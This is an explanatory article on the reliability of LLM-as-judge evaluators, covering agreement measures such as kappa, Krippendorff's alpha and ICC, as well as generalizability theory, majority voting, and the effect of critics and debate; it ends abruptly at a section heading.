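# How consistent LLM evaluators are, and whether adding a critic helps

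## What an LLM evaluator is and how its agreement is measured

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from very large collections of text and write by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers need to know which of two models writes better answers, or whether a new version has become worse. A program can check the answer to a multiplication problem, but a summary or a piece of advice has no answer key. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers now give much of this grading to another language model.

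An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate another system's output. Its verdicts help rank models on public leaderboards, supply preference data for training new models, and pick out answers for safety review. But a judge can give different verdicts on the same answers, and judges disagree with each other and with people. Some developers therefore collect several verdicts or have a second model criticize the first verdict. To find out whether this helps, they need a measure of agreement, and the common ones do not all measure the same thing.

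### Judges, critics, debates and panels

In pointwise judging, the judge sees one answer and returns a score or label. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) studies judges on several benchmarks (standard test sets), including SummEval, which has 1,700 examples in which raters score machine-written summaries from 1 to 5. One summary, of an article about a 14-year-old footballer, ends with the claim that he "has attracted interest from Barcelona to Barcelona." Its scores are 3 for coherence, 5 for consistency with the article, 4 for fluency and 3 for relevance. An LLM judge doing this task receives the article, the summary and the scoring instructions, and returns a number.

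In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same question and returns the better one, or a tie if the instructions allow it. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A recommends cold water and answer B recommends bleach. The judge returns "A". Some benchmarks use finer verdicts. Arena-Hard, a collection of difficult prompts, allows five: a strong or slight preference for either answer, and a tie.

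According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise verdicts are central to collecting preferences, while tasks that need an absolute grade, such as giving a student partial credit for a mathematical solution, call for pointwise scores. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) names another format, listwise judging, which ranks a whole list of answers. The choice of format can affect the conclusion. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two judges 29 pairs of strong answers. When the judges scored each answer alone, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for one judge and 0.36 for the other. They still named winners when they saw the two answers together.

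A critic is a model call that comments on or challenges a judge's first verdict before the final verdict. If a judge gives the football summary 4 for coherence, the critic might point out the repeated "Barcelona", and the judge would then keep or lower the score. The critic does not vote, so it can change the result only through its comments.

A debate evaluator has two or more model agents exchange arguments before a verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) paired two judges and let them rebut each other for up to three rounds. The agents read each other's arguments, so their final positions are not independent.

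A panel combines several independent judgments by voting or averaging. The judgments may come from one model sampled several times or from different models. Yang and colleagues tested both kinds and called them "juries".

### Where variation enters

Even when the answers under evaluation stay exactly the same, a verdict can change for at least six reasons.

Token sampling is the most familiar reason an LLM evaluator's verdict can change between runs. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how the software chooses among them. At temperatures above zero, the software draws at random, so two runs can produce different reasoning and then different verdicts. At zero, it always takes the most probable token, which in theory gives the same text every time.

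In practice it often does not, because of the serving hardware and the way servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. The sum depends on the order in a common 16-bit number format, but not in a 32-bit format. The number of graphics chips, their type and the number of requests in a batch all affect the order of such sums inside a model. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In one of their examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, and the two texts differed from that token on.

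Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied across the combinations in 16-bit arithmetic, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, but did not vary in 32-bit. A judge that reasons before its verdict produces text in the same way, though these results are for answers to mathematics problems rather than verdicts.

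Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which traces most of the variation in hosted models' outputs to changing server load, because load determines batch size. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes specialized low-level code that makes outputs identical regardless of the batch. A laboratory that runs its own judge can install such code, but customers of a hosted model have to rely on the provider to do so.

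Answer order matters in pairwise judging because many judges favour answers in a particular position. A common precaution is to judge each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts. Studies differ in whether they keep the order fixed between reruns. Yagubyan randomized it, so the instability in that study includes order effects as well as sampling variation.

Prompt wording covers the criteria, the description of the task and the form of the reply. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) kept 500 Arena-Hard prompts and their answers fixed and varied the instructions in eight ways. Such changes often alter more than one thing. The version that asked for a verdict without reasoning also dropped the instructions for the judge to write its own answer first and to check for errors, so Yorke treats each version as a package of changes.

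The choice of judge model can also affect scores. When a score changes after a developer replaces the judge, the new judge may be more capable, have different biases, or produce output that the software reads differently. Yang and colleagues call this the evaluator-replacement ambiguity and point out that accuracy figures alone cannot resolve it.

Finally, some code has to read the verdict out of the judge's text. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that searched each reply for CORRECT before INCORRECT. INCORRECT contains CORRECT, so the program counted every INCORRECT as CORRECT. The researchers noticed because the totals contradicted transcripts they had read by hand. In the debate experiment by Yang and colleagues, the code recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first-round verdict, and it did not log how often this happened. *A Function-Level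 Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) suggests how much unreadable replies can affect a score. For three output formats that the standard program could not read, a more tolerant reading moved the benchmark score by 0.03 to 0.10.

The scoring rules applied after that step can matter too. Yorke averages the verdicts from the two answer orders, so a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other count as a win. When Yorke counted those cases as ties instead, the share of prompts whose outcome changed when the same evaluation was rerun fell from 21.2% to 19.3%.

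### Raw agreement and flip rate

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two sets of verdicts match. The two sets may come from two judges, from a judge and a person, or from one judge run twice on the same input. The last case measures self-agreement, also known as test-retest or intra-rater reliability. Raw agreement depends on which items are counted. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, leave out pairs that people labelled as ties when they report raw agreement with human labels, so their percentages are not comparable with ones that include ties.

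Flip rate describes many runs on one item. It is the share of runs that depart from that item's most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (number of runs with the most common verdict ÷ total number of runs)

If a judge compares the same two answers 50 times and returns A in 43 runs and B in 7, the flip rate is 1 − 43/50, or 0.14.

With a flip rate of 14%, the chance that a second run will contradict the first is about 24%. Two runs disagree if one gives A and the other B, in either order, so the probability is 2 × 0.14 × 0.86. This is higher than the flip rate because the flip rate compares each run with the majority verdict. Someone who runs a judge once does not know the majority verdict, and may already have drawn the minority one.

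Yagubyan makes this mistake, taking average flip rates near 14% to mean that about one evaluation in seven would change on a rerun. The correct figure depends on how the instability is spread over the items. If every item had two possible outcomes and a flip rate of 14%, two runs would disagree on 24% of items. If instead 72% of items never changed and the other 28% were equally likely to get either outcome, the average flip rate would still be 14%, but two runs would disagree on only 14% of items. These are the highest and lowest disagreement rates possible with two outcomes and that average flip rate. Yagubyan's items were very uneven, with median flip rates of 4% and 6%, so the actual disagreement rate was probably below 24%.

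With only two possible verdicts, a flip rate cannot exceed 50%, because one verdict always has at least half the runs. Ties add a third verdict and allow higher rates, such as the 56% for Yagubyan's least stable item.

The position flip rate, a separate measure, is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places. Some of those verdicts would have changed anyway on a rerun with the answers in the same order, so the whole rate can't be attributed to order without comparing it with such a rerun.

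### Correcting for chance

Two raters who label at random will still agree some of the time, and they will agree very often if both use one label for nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two sets of labels, removes the agreement that the label frequencies alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

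Suppose a judge marks the same 200 answers as pass or fail in two separate runs. Each run passes 90% of the answers, and the two runs agree on 85% of them.

| | Second run: pass | Second run: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run: pass | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| First run: fail | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

By chance, both runs would pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, about 0.17. It is so low because, as the table shows, only five of the 20 answers that failed in the first run failed again in the second. Despite 85% agreement, a developer who wanted a list of bad answers would get a mostly different list from each run.

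If half the answers passed in each run, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. In a more uneven example from Haldar and Hockenmaier, two raters who each use the same label 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

This sensitivity to label frequencies is also the main complaint against kappa. Medical statisticians have argued over it for decades, because kappa can be low while raw agreement is high. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that this happens when one outcome dominates, either because most cases really belong there or because a rater favors that label. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also gives kappa's dependence on prevalence as the major concern. The low kappa in the example above could mean that the judge cannot recognize bad answers,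 or that the test set contained very few clearly bad ones. Because kappa cannot distinguish these explanations, it is safer to publish the label counts next to it and to avoid comparing kappas from test sets with very different pass rates.

Raw agreement is still the right measure of how often a verdict will repeat, but kappa is more useful for checking whether the verdicts distinguish one answer from another.

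### Ordered and continuous scores

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a score of 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa reduces the penalty for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha goes further. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

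Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings, and the user chooses how to measure the distance between two values. Krippendorff works through a case with four observers, 12 items and five categories, in which seven of the 48 ratings are missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the categories are treated as names, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.85 if they are treated as numbers with meaningful distances between them. It rises because many of the conflicting ratings were only one step apart. On the pass/fail example above, alpha is about 0.17, nearly the same as kappa.

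The choice of distance also matters for pairwise verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier treat "A", "tie" and "B" as an ordered scale, so a change from A to B counts as a larger disagreement than a change from A to a tie. They take 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement.

The usual measure for continuous scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of score variance due to real differences between items rather than to raters or noise. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) illustrates this with invented measurements of spinal movement. The true values have a variance of 9.6 and the errors have a variance of 12.8, so reliability is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8), or 0.43. In real studies nobody knows the true values, so statistical software estimates both variances from repeated scores.

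The ICC has ten forms, which can give different results on the same data, so a paper that reports an ICC should name the form. The important choice for judges is between consistency and absolute agreement. If a second run scores every answer exactly one point higher than the first, the ICC is perfect for consistency but not for absolute agreement. Koo and Li recommend absolute agreement for test-retest studies. They call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent, but warn that an ICC can be low simply because the items barely differ.

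That warning applies to judges. Suppose repeated scores for a single answer have a variance of 0.25. If the answers' real quality has a variance of 4, the ICC is 4 / 4.25, or 0.94. If all the answers are good and their quality has a variance of only 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.50 with the same judge noise. Yagubyan's paired answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which leaves little real variation for an ICC to measure.

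| Kind of verdict | Example | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without an order | Pass or fail | Raw agreement; flip rate for many runs; Cohen's kappa for two sets of verdicts; nominal alpha for more |
| Ordered scores | 1 to 5; or A, tie, B | Weighted kappa; ordinal alpha |
| Continuous scores | A mark from 0 to 100 | ICC; interval alpha |

### Consistency is not validity

When a judge is compared with itself, none of these measures shows that a verdict is right. A judge that always picks the first answer will repeat every verdict when rerun on the same pairs in the same order, so its raw agreement is 100% and its flip rate is zero. Kappa is undefined in this case, because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. When the answers swap places, the judge prefers the other answer every time, so its position flip rate is 100%. If the better answer comes first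 in half the pairs, the judge is right half the time and its kappa with the correct labels is zero.

A judge that always picks the first answer would score 100% on a test set that always put the better answer first. Norman and colleagues report that RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, had this layout, and they randomized the positions before using it. They also found a milder form of this bias in real models. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest test-retest reliability in their study (0.992), yet favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts.

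Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* compares this defect to that of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Taking more measurements reduces random error but not systematic error. Several judges can share a bias and agree on the wrong verdict, so agreement among judges does not establish validity either. Establishing validity requires comparing the verdicts with correct answers or, where no correct answer exists, with human labels.

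The textbook chapter also argues that an unreliable measurement cannot be valid. This holds for individual verdicts, but averages can be much steadier. In Yorke's three unchanged runs, a fifth of the individual outcomes changed between runs, but the overall score moved by only about one point in 100 because changes in favour of one model largely cancelled changes in favour of the other. Such a judge may be good enough to compare two models over 500 prompts but still be a poor source of training labels for individual prompts.

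## What repetition, panels and critics can do in theory

Averaging verdicts can cancel errors, as it did in Yorke's overall score, but only if the errors differ from one verdict to the next. An error that every verdict shares remains in the average. Whether it is worth rerunning a judge, adding other judges or adding a critic therefore depends on where the errors come from.

### The parts of a score

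A simple measurement model treats a score as a sum of four parts:

score = item quality + judge bias + judge-by-item effect + run-to-run noise

Suppose an answer deserves 7 out of 10. The judge scores every answer half a point too high, which is its bias. It also takes a full point off this answer for using bullet points, which is a judge-by-item effect because most other judges ignore them. Finally, this run happens to score the answer 0.3 points above the judge's usual score for it. The result is 7 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.3, or 6.8.

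Only the last part changes on a rerun. The average of a hundred runs will be close to 6.5, a very steady score but half a point too low. A second judge would have its own bias and its own reaction to bullet points, and some of those errors would cancel the first judge's.

If these effects are independent and average out to zero across judges, the error in an average over several judges has this variance:

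error variance = (judge bias variance + judge-by-item variance) ÷ judges + noise variance ÷ (judges × runs per judge)

The number of runs appears only in the noise term. The table compares two ways of using five calls to evaluate an item, based on invented variances.

| Part | Single score | One judge, five runs | Five judges, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Judge-by-item effect | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
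| Run-to-run noise | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total error variance | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

Judge bias matters when the developer applies a pass mark or when different judges score different answers. If one judge scores every answer and only their order matters, the judge's leniency has no effect, because it raises all the scores equally.

Rerunning the judges or adding more doesn't remove an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives extra credit for length, the model's estimate of item quality includes that credit. Changing the design can sometimes help. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter, randomizing the order of two answers turns a fixed preference for one position into noise, which averaging can then reduce.

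### Estimating the parts

Generalizability theory, the standard method for estimating these variances, comes from educational testing, where the judges are examiners. Classical test theory combines all error into one term (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025), whereas generalizability theory has separate terms for raters, test items and occasions.

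The work has two stages. In a G-study, several judges score the same items several times, and the researcher estimates the variance of each part. In a D-study, the researcher puts those variances into a formula like the one above to project the reliability of designs that nobody has run yet. The usual summary is the generalizability coefficient:

coefficient = item variance ÷ (item variance + error variance that affects the ranking)

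If the items in the table have a quality variance of 1 and judge bias does not affect the ranking, the coefficient is 0.67 for a single score, 0.75 for one judge run five times and 0.91 for five judges. Unlimited runs of the one judge would raise the coefficient only to 0.77.

A G-study needs more than one judge or prompt. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had one model check 180 short answers against ten-point checklists and computed KR-20, a common reliability coefficient, from its verdicts. The coefficient was 0.5223, compared with 0.5231 for error-free verdicts, so it mostly described the set of answers. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

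It also needs repeated runs, because a single run cannot separate a judge-by-item effect from noise. Each repeat must produce a new response. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that the service connecting the study to its judges had returned stored copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of the repeat calls. Run-to-run noise appeared to be zero until Anand noticed the duplicate response identifiers.

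*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows how misleading reruns alone can be. Its example uses simulated scores, so it illustrates the method but doesn't measure how large these effects are in real judges. Three models score 120 English learners' requests for a deadline extension, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each combination. For a single model and wording, the median Krippendorff's alpha between runs is 0.93. When other models and wordings count as equally acceptable, the coefficient for a single score is 0.74, and five runs raise it only to 0.78. Four calls spread over two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88.

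Kishore also built in a bonus for length that all three models shared. It showed up in none of the reliability figures, only in a comparison with the simulated human scores, where the gap between models and humans grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judges rated 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the benchmark's average score, and judge-by-item effects for another 16.7%. Rerun noise was a large part of the variance in individual ratings, but averaging over items, prompts and reruns reduced its share of the variance of the mean to less than 0.5%. Messing projects that moving from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times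 the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight reruns would cut it by only about 5% more, at 120 times the original cost.

The 43.8% is a rough figure because three judges are a small sample for estimating how much judges vary. In Kishore's simulation, also with three models, the 95% confidence interval for the variance between judges ran from 0.02 to 4.14.

When comparing systems rather than individual answers, the important source of error is the judge-by-system effect, in which one judge consistently scores a system's answers higher than other judges do. Adding test questions does not reduce this effect, so it limits how reliable a single judge can be. Anand estimated this ceiling at 0.60 for MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, using nine judges that included a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models as judges, it was 0.80. When judges chose between two answers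 instead of scoring one, the ceiling was 0.99 on a mixed set of questions, though that estimate is based on only 11 systems. A judge's reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judging format and the set of judges it is meant to generalize to.

### What averaging reruns does to the ICC

If run-to-run noise is the only error of interest, one short formula gives the benefit of averaging. Let r be the ICC of a single run. The rest of the variance, 1 − r, is noise, and averaging K runs divides it by K. The reliability of the average is then r ÷ (r + (1 − r)/K), which simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula:

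reliability of K runs = K × r ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × r)

del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, provide figures to try it on. They asked models to plan an asteroid-mining mission for GTOC 12, the twelfth Global Trajectory Optimization Competition, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark each plan against 26 yes-or-no criteria. To test the judge, they had it mark 20 plans five times each. The ICC for a single run was 0.748. For an average of five runs, the formula gives:

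5 × 0.748 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 3.740 ÷ 3.992 = 0.937

The study reports exactly 0.937. The Spearman-Brown formula also reproduces the ends of the reported confidence interval, which go from 0.59 and 0.87 for one run to 0.88 and 0.97 for five. Both ICCs come from the same 100 scores, and the formula links them algebraically, so the predicted and reported values would have matched for any judge. The match therefore confirms the arithmetic but is not independent evidence that averaging works.

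The gains shrink quickly. From the same starting point, two runs give 0.856 and ten give 0.967.

The 0.937 describes how well one average from Gemini 2.5 Pro would agree with another from the same model. Other judges scored the plans differently. In a smaller test with about ten plans per model, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave plans by OpenAI's o3 an average of 19.63 and its own plans 16.00. GPT-5 reversed the order, giving o3's plans 13.19 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 14.00. Some of that reversal may be chance, but rerunning Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have revealed it.

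### Majority votes

With labels instead of numbers, the natural way to combine verdicts is a majority vote. Suppose each of five votes is right with probability 0.70, and the errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or all five votes are right:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The first two lines begin with the number of ways to choose which votes are right. The total is 0.837, well above the 0.70 for a single vote. But voting lowers accuracy when each vote is more likely to be wrong than right. If each vote is right with probability 0.40, the majority is right with probability 0.317.

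Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a more general result for questions with several possible answers. If the correct answer is the single most likely one, even if its probability is well under 50%, a large enough vote among independent agents will almost certainly choose it. By the same reasoning, if a wrong answer is the most likely one, a larger vote is more likely to choose it.

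Two judges can have the same average accuracy but make errors in different patterns. One might have a 70% chance of being right on every item, while another might always be right on 70% of items and always wrong on the rest. Taking a majority vote over five verdicts raises the first judge's accuracy to 83.7% but leaves the second's at 70%. The second judge's error correlation, written rho, is 1 because its votes on any item are either all right or all wrong.

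Real judges fall between these extremes, and a beta-binomial model describes the range. Each item has its own probability q that a vote on it will be right. Across items, q follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues set its two parameters from the average accuracy p and the error correlation:

alpha = p × s and beta = (1 − p) × s, where s = 1/rho − 1

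This alpha is unrelated to Krippendorff's. The probability that exactly k of K votes are right is

C(K, k) × B(k + alpha, K − k + beta) ÷ B(alpha, beta)

where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes from K, and B is the beta function, which statistical software provides. With p = 0.70 and rho = 0.7, s is 0.429, alpha is 0.300 and beta is 0.129. The probabilities of three, four and five right votes are then 0.058, 0.084 and 0.564, which add up to 0.706. Five votes have gained about half a percentage point.

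| Error correlation (rho) | Accuracy of five votes, each 70% accurate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.837 |
| 0.1 | 0.794 |
| 0.3 | 0.744 |
| 0.5 | 0.719 |
| 0.7 | 0.706 |
| 0.9 | 0.701 |
| 1 | 0.700 |

At a correlation of 0.7, all five votes are right on 56% of items and all five are wrong on 18%. Voting can change the verdict only on the remaining 26%, where it corrects some wrong first votes but also overturns some right ones. Even an unlimited number of votes would raise accuracy only to about 0.708.

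High self-agreement is a warning of exactly this. When there are two possible verdicts, two runs agree if both are right or both are wrong, so:

agreement between two runs = 1 − 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − rho)

A judge with 70% accuracy and independent errors would give the same verdict twice on only 58% of items. If its errors had a correlation of 0.7, it would do so on 87%. A judge that nearly always repeats its verdicts also repeats its mistakes, so extra votes from it add little information. Yang and colleagues measured correlations from 0.66 to 0.97 among repeated votes by the same model on LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately tricky comparisons.

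A mixed panel can do better, but only if its members make their mistakes on different items. Using models from different companies does not guarantee this, since they may share training data or misread a prompt in the same way.

### What a critic changes

The voting formulas do not apply to a critic. The critic has read the judge's verdict, and often the reasoning behind it, so its errors are not independent of the judge's, even if the two are different models.

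The critic may add information, for example by running code that the judge only read or by finding a sentence in the source that the judge missed. It may anchor on the first verdict and supply more reasons for it, in which case the final verdict matches the first but is not independent support for it. Or the critic may add noise by raising objections that have little to do with whether the verdict was right.

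Two rates determine the effect on accuracy: the share of wrong verdicts that the critic stage corrects (c), and the share of right verdicts that it overturns (h, for harm). For verdicts with two options:

final accuracy = p × (1 − h) + (1 − p) × c

The examples below use a judge that is right 70% of the time.

| Effect of the critic | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned | Final accuracy |
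|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors on the verdict | 0% | 0% | 0.700 |
| Adds noise | 20% | 20% | 0.620 |
| Adds information | 30% | 10% | 0.720 |
| Adds information but objects too often | 30% | 15% | 0.685 |

The critic in the last row is twice as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a right one, but it still lowers accuracy because right verdicts outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one. A critic raises accuracy only if c/h exceeds p/(1 − p). That threshold is 2.3 for a judge with 70% accuracy and 9 for a judge with 90%, so a more accurate judge needs a more selective critic.

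### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues go further and argue that debate does not tend to improve accuracy. In their model, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. An exchange of comments between a critic and a judge is a small version of the same process.

Each agent in the model has a count for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count, which is also the probability that the agent will give that answer. After each round, the agent adds one count for every answer it has read, including its own.

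Suppose five identical agents each start with 7 counts for the correct answer and 3 for a wrong one, so each has a belief of 0.70 in the correct answer. If all five answer correctly, each agent's belief rises to 12/15, or 0.80. If only two do, it falls to 9/15, or 0.60. On average 3.5 of the five answers are correct, so the expected belief after the round is (7 + 3.5) ÷ (10 + 5), which is still 0.70. A process whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example.

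The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, itself included. This holds when identical agents all read each other. It also holds when an agent reads only its own previous answer, so self-revision is neutral too in this model. The condition can fail when agents read only some of the others. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, where only the first answers correctly. After one round their beliefs are 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4, and the middle agent's belief no longer equals the average of the three. The condition can also fail when agents start with different beliefs, though the group's pooled belief remains a martingale if all of them read each other and have equal total counts.

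Debate can leave each agent's average accuracy unchanged and still make the majority vote less accurate. In the example with five agents, a majority vote before the debate is right with probability 0.837. After one round, each agent is still right 70% of the time on average, but all five now share a belief shifted by the same random answers. Their errors are therefore correlated, and the vote is right with probability 0.826. This loss is small, but it would be larger if the agents had started with fewer counts, because the first round would then move their beliefs further. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a single round of debate erases the disagreement among a panel of judges.

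The main weakness of the argument is that the agents only count answers, so a correct proof and a bad guess move another agent's belief by the same amount. People who favour debate expect good arguments to be more persuasive than bad ones, and the model leaves that possibility out. It therefore shows that exchanging answers is not enough, but leaves open whether exchanging arguments would help.

Choi and colleagues also checked whether the average accuracy of real agents stays flat over five rounds. One small model's accuracy barely changed on common-sense questions, from 0.823 to 0.834. On formal logic it fell from 0.494 to 0.405, a larger decline than "neutral" suggests. Debate can also be harmful. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that judges' consistency in tests for bias dropped after the first round.

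### When a critic escapes it

Using the same kind of counts, suppose a judge has 7 for the correct verdict and 3 for the wrong one, and a critic's comment adds 5 to whichever verdict it supports. If the critic supports the correct verdict with probability 0.70, the judge's expected belief in that verdict stays at 0.70. At 0.90 it rises to (7 + 4.5) ÷ 15, or 0.77, and at 0.60 it falls to 0.67. When every comment carries the same weight, the critic helps only if it is more likely than the judge to be right about that item. A critic with a reference answer, a working calculator or more relevant knowledge could meet this condition. A second call to the same model with the same input has no obvious advantage, unless the extra reasoning catches mistakes in the first.

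A critic that is no more accurate than the judge can still help if it is more confident when it is right. Suppose it is right with probability 0.70, but its comments add 5 counts when it is right and only 2 when it is wrong, because it hedges more on the items it gets wrong. The judge's expected belief in the correct answer rises from 7/10 to 0.7 × 12/15 + 0.3 × 7/12, or 0.735. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves more generally that if confidence rises with correctness, the expected belief in the correct answer drifts upward. It also finds that choosing more diverse initial answers raises the starting accuracy without changing the neutral process that follows.

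Other extensions of the theory also rely on a signal that favours the truth. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), each agent forms a "private critique" after reading the others, and training is meant to align this critique with the correct answer. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assumes that agents argue more persuasively when defending the correct answer. Choi and colleagues produced the effect artificially by locking in any correct answer. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 0.68, compared with 0.50 in ordinary debate. This method requires already knowing the answers, but the result shows how much accuracy the agents were losing by abandoning correct ones.

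*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025), under which debate beats an initial majority vote. The two results are compatible because they start from different assumptions about what agents learn from one another. Which assumptions fit may depend on the model. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate between copies of Qwen2.5-3B gained little over voting, much as the martingale result predicts, while copies of the newer Qwen3-4B kept gaining over several rounds under the same procedure.

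## Running the same judgment again

To use the formulas above, a developer needs to know how much a judge's verdicts vary when the input stays the same. On MT-Bench alone, published reliability figures for repeated runs range from 0.27 in one study to 0.99 in another. The studies used different temperatures, models, test items and statistics, and some of these differences matter much more than others.

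### Repeated runs with sampling on

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested three open models as judges: Llama 3.1 70B, a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B. Each model judged every item three times at temperature 0.6 with the same prompt.

Their simplest task came from SummaC, a benchmark of 5,212 summaries. The judge decides whether each summary is consistent with its source. In one example, the article describes a white humpback whale swimming off New South Wales, but the summary wrongly says that scientists have reported a whale's capture off the Western Isles. Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for the DeepSeek model and 0.79 for Qwen. On SummEval, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges repeated their coherence and consistency scores fairly well, but all three judges had low alphas for fluency.

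On MT-Bench, the judges compared pairs of conversations and could call a tie. Alpha over 761 comparisons was 0.265 for Llama, 0.507 for the DeepSeek model and 0.563 for Qwen. Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons. Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried to make the judges more consistent on SummaC by adding worked examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning, but no alpha changed by more than 0.02.

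Yagubyan used fewer items and many more runs. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 closely matched pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. Their mean flip rates were 13.3% and 13.9%, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 8% to 20%, which were wide because there were so few pairs. Flip rates varied widely between pairs. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight pairs and GPT-4.1-mini never did on ten, but each had a flip rate above 20% on eight others. Coding questions were among the least consistent, with average flip rates of 39% and 22%, but there were only three of them.

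These rates include position effects, because Yagubyan shuffled the answer order between runs. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate near 50% in this design, even though its verdict would never change if the order stayed fixed. The paper also uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer written by GPT-4o-mini, so it is unclear whether its verdict counts are by position or by model.

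The same judge can look much more consistent on another task. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) sampled five scores per answer on BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark with hand-written marking criteria for each question. Alpha was 0.908 for GPT-4o and 0.806 for Llama 3.1 70B, which had reached only 0.33 and 0.27 in Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests. The detailed prompt was not the main reason, since Llama's alpha fell only to 0.758 when Yamauchi and colleagues removed both the criteria and the reference answer. A wider spread of quality among the answers could explain part of the difference, because it raises alpha even if the noise stays the same.

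That effect probably helps explain why exam marking can look almost perfectly stable. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model marked 435 exam copies four times against 28 criteria, for a total out of 40. The class average stayed between 15.09 and 15.18 points, and the intraclass correlation for a single run was 0.991. When Yagubyan's judges scored each answer alone 50 times, their intraclass correlations were 0.58 and 0.77. Each exam mark adds up many small decisions, so some errors cancel out, and the students' work varied far more than Yagubyan's answers, which were uniformly strong.

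### Repeated runs at temperature zero

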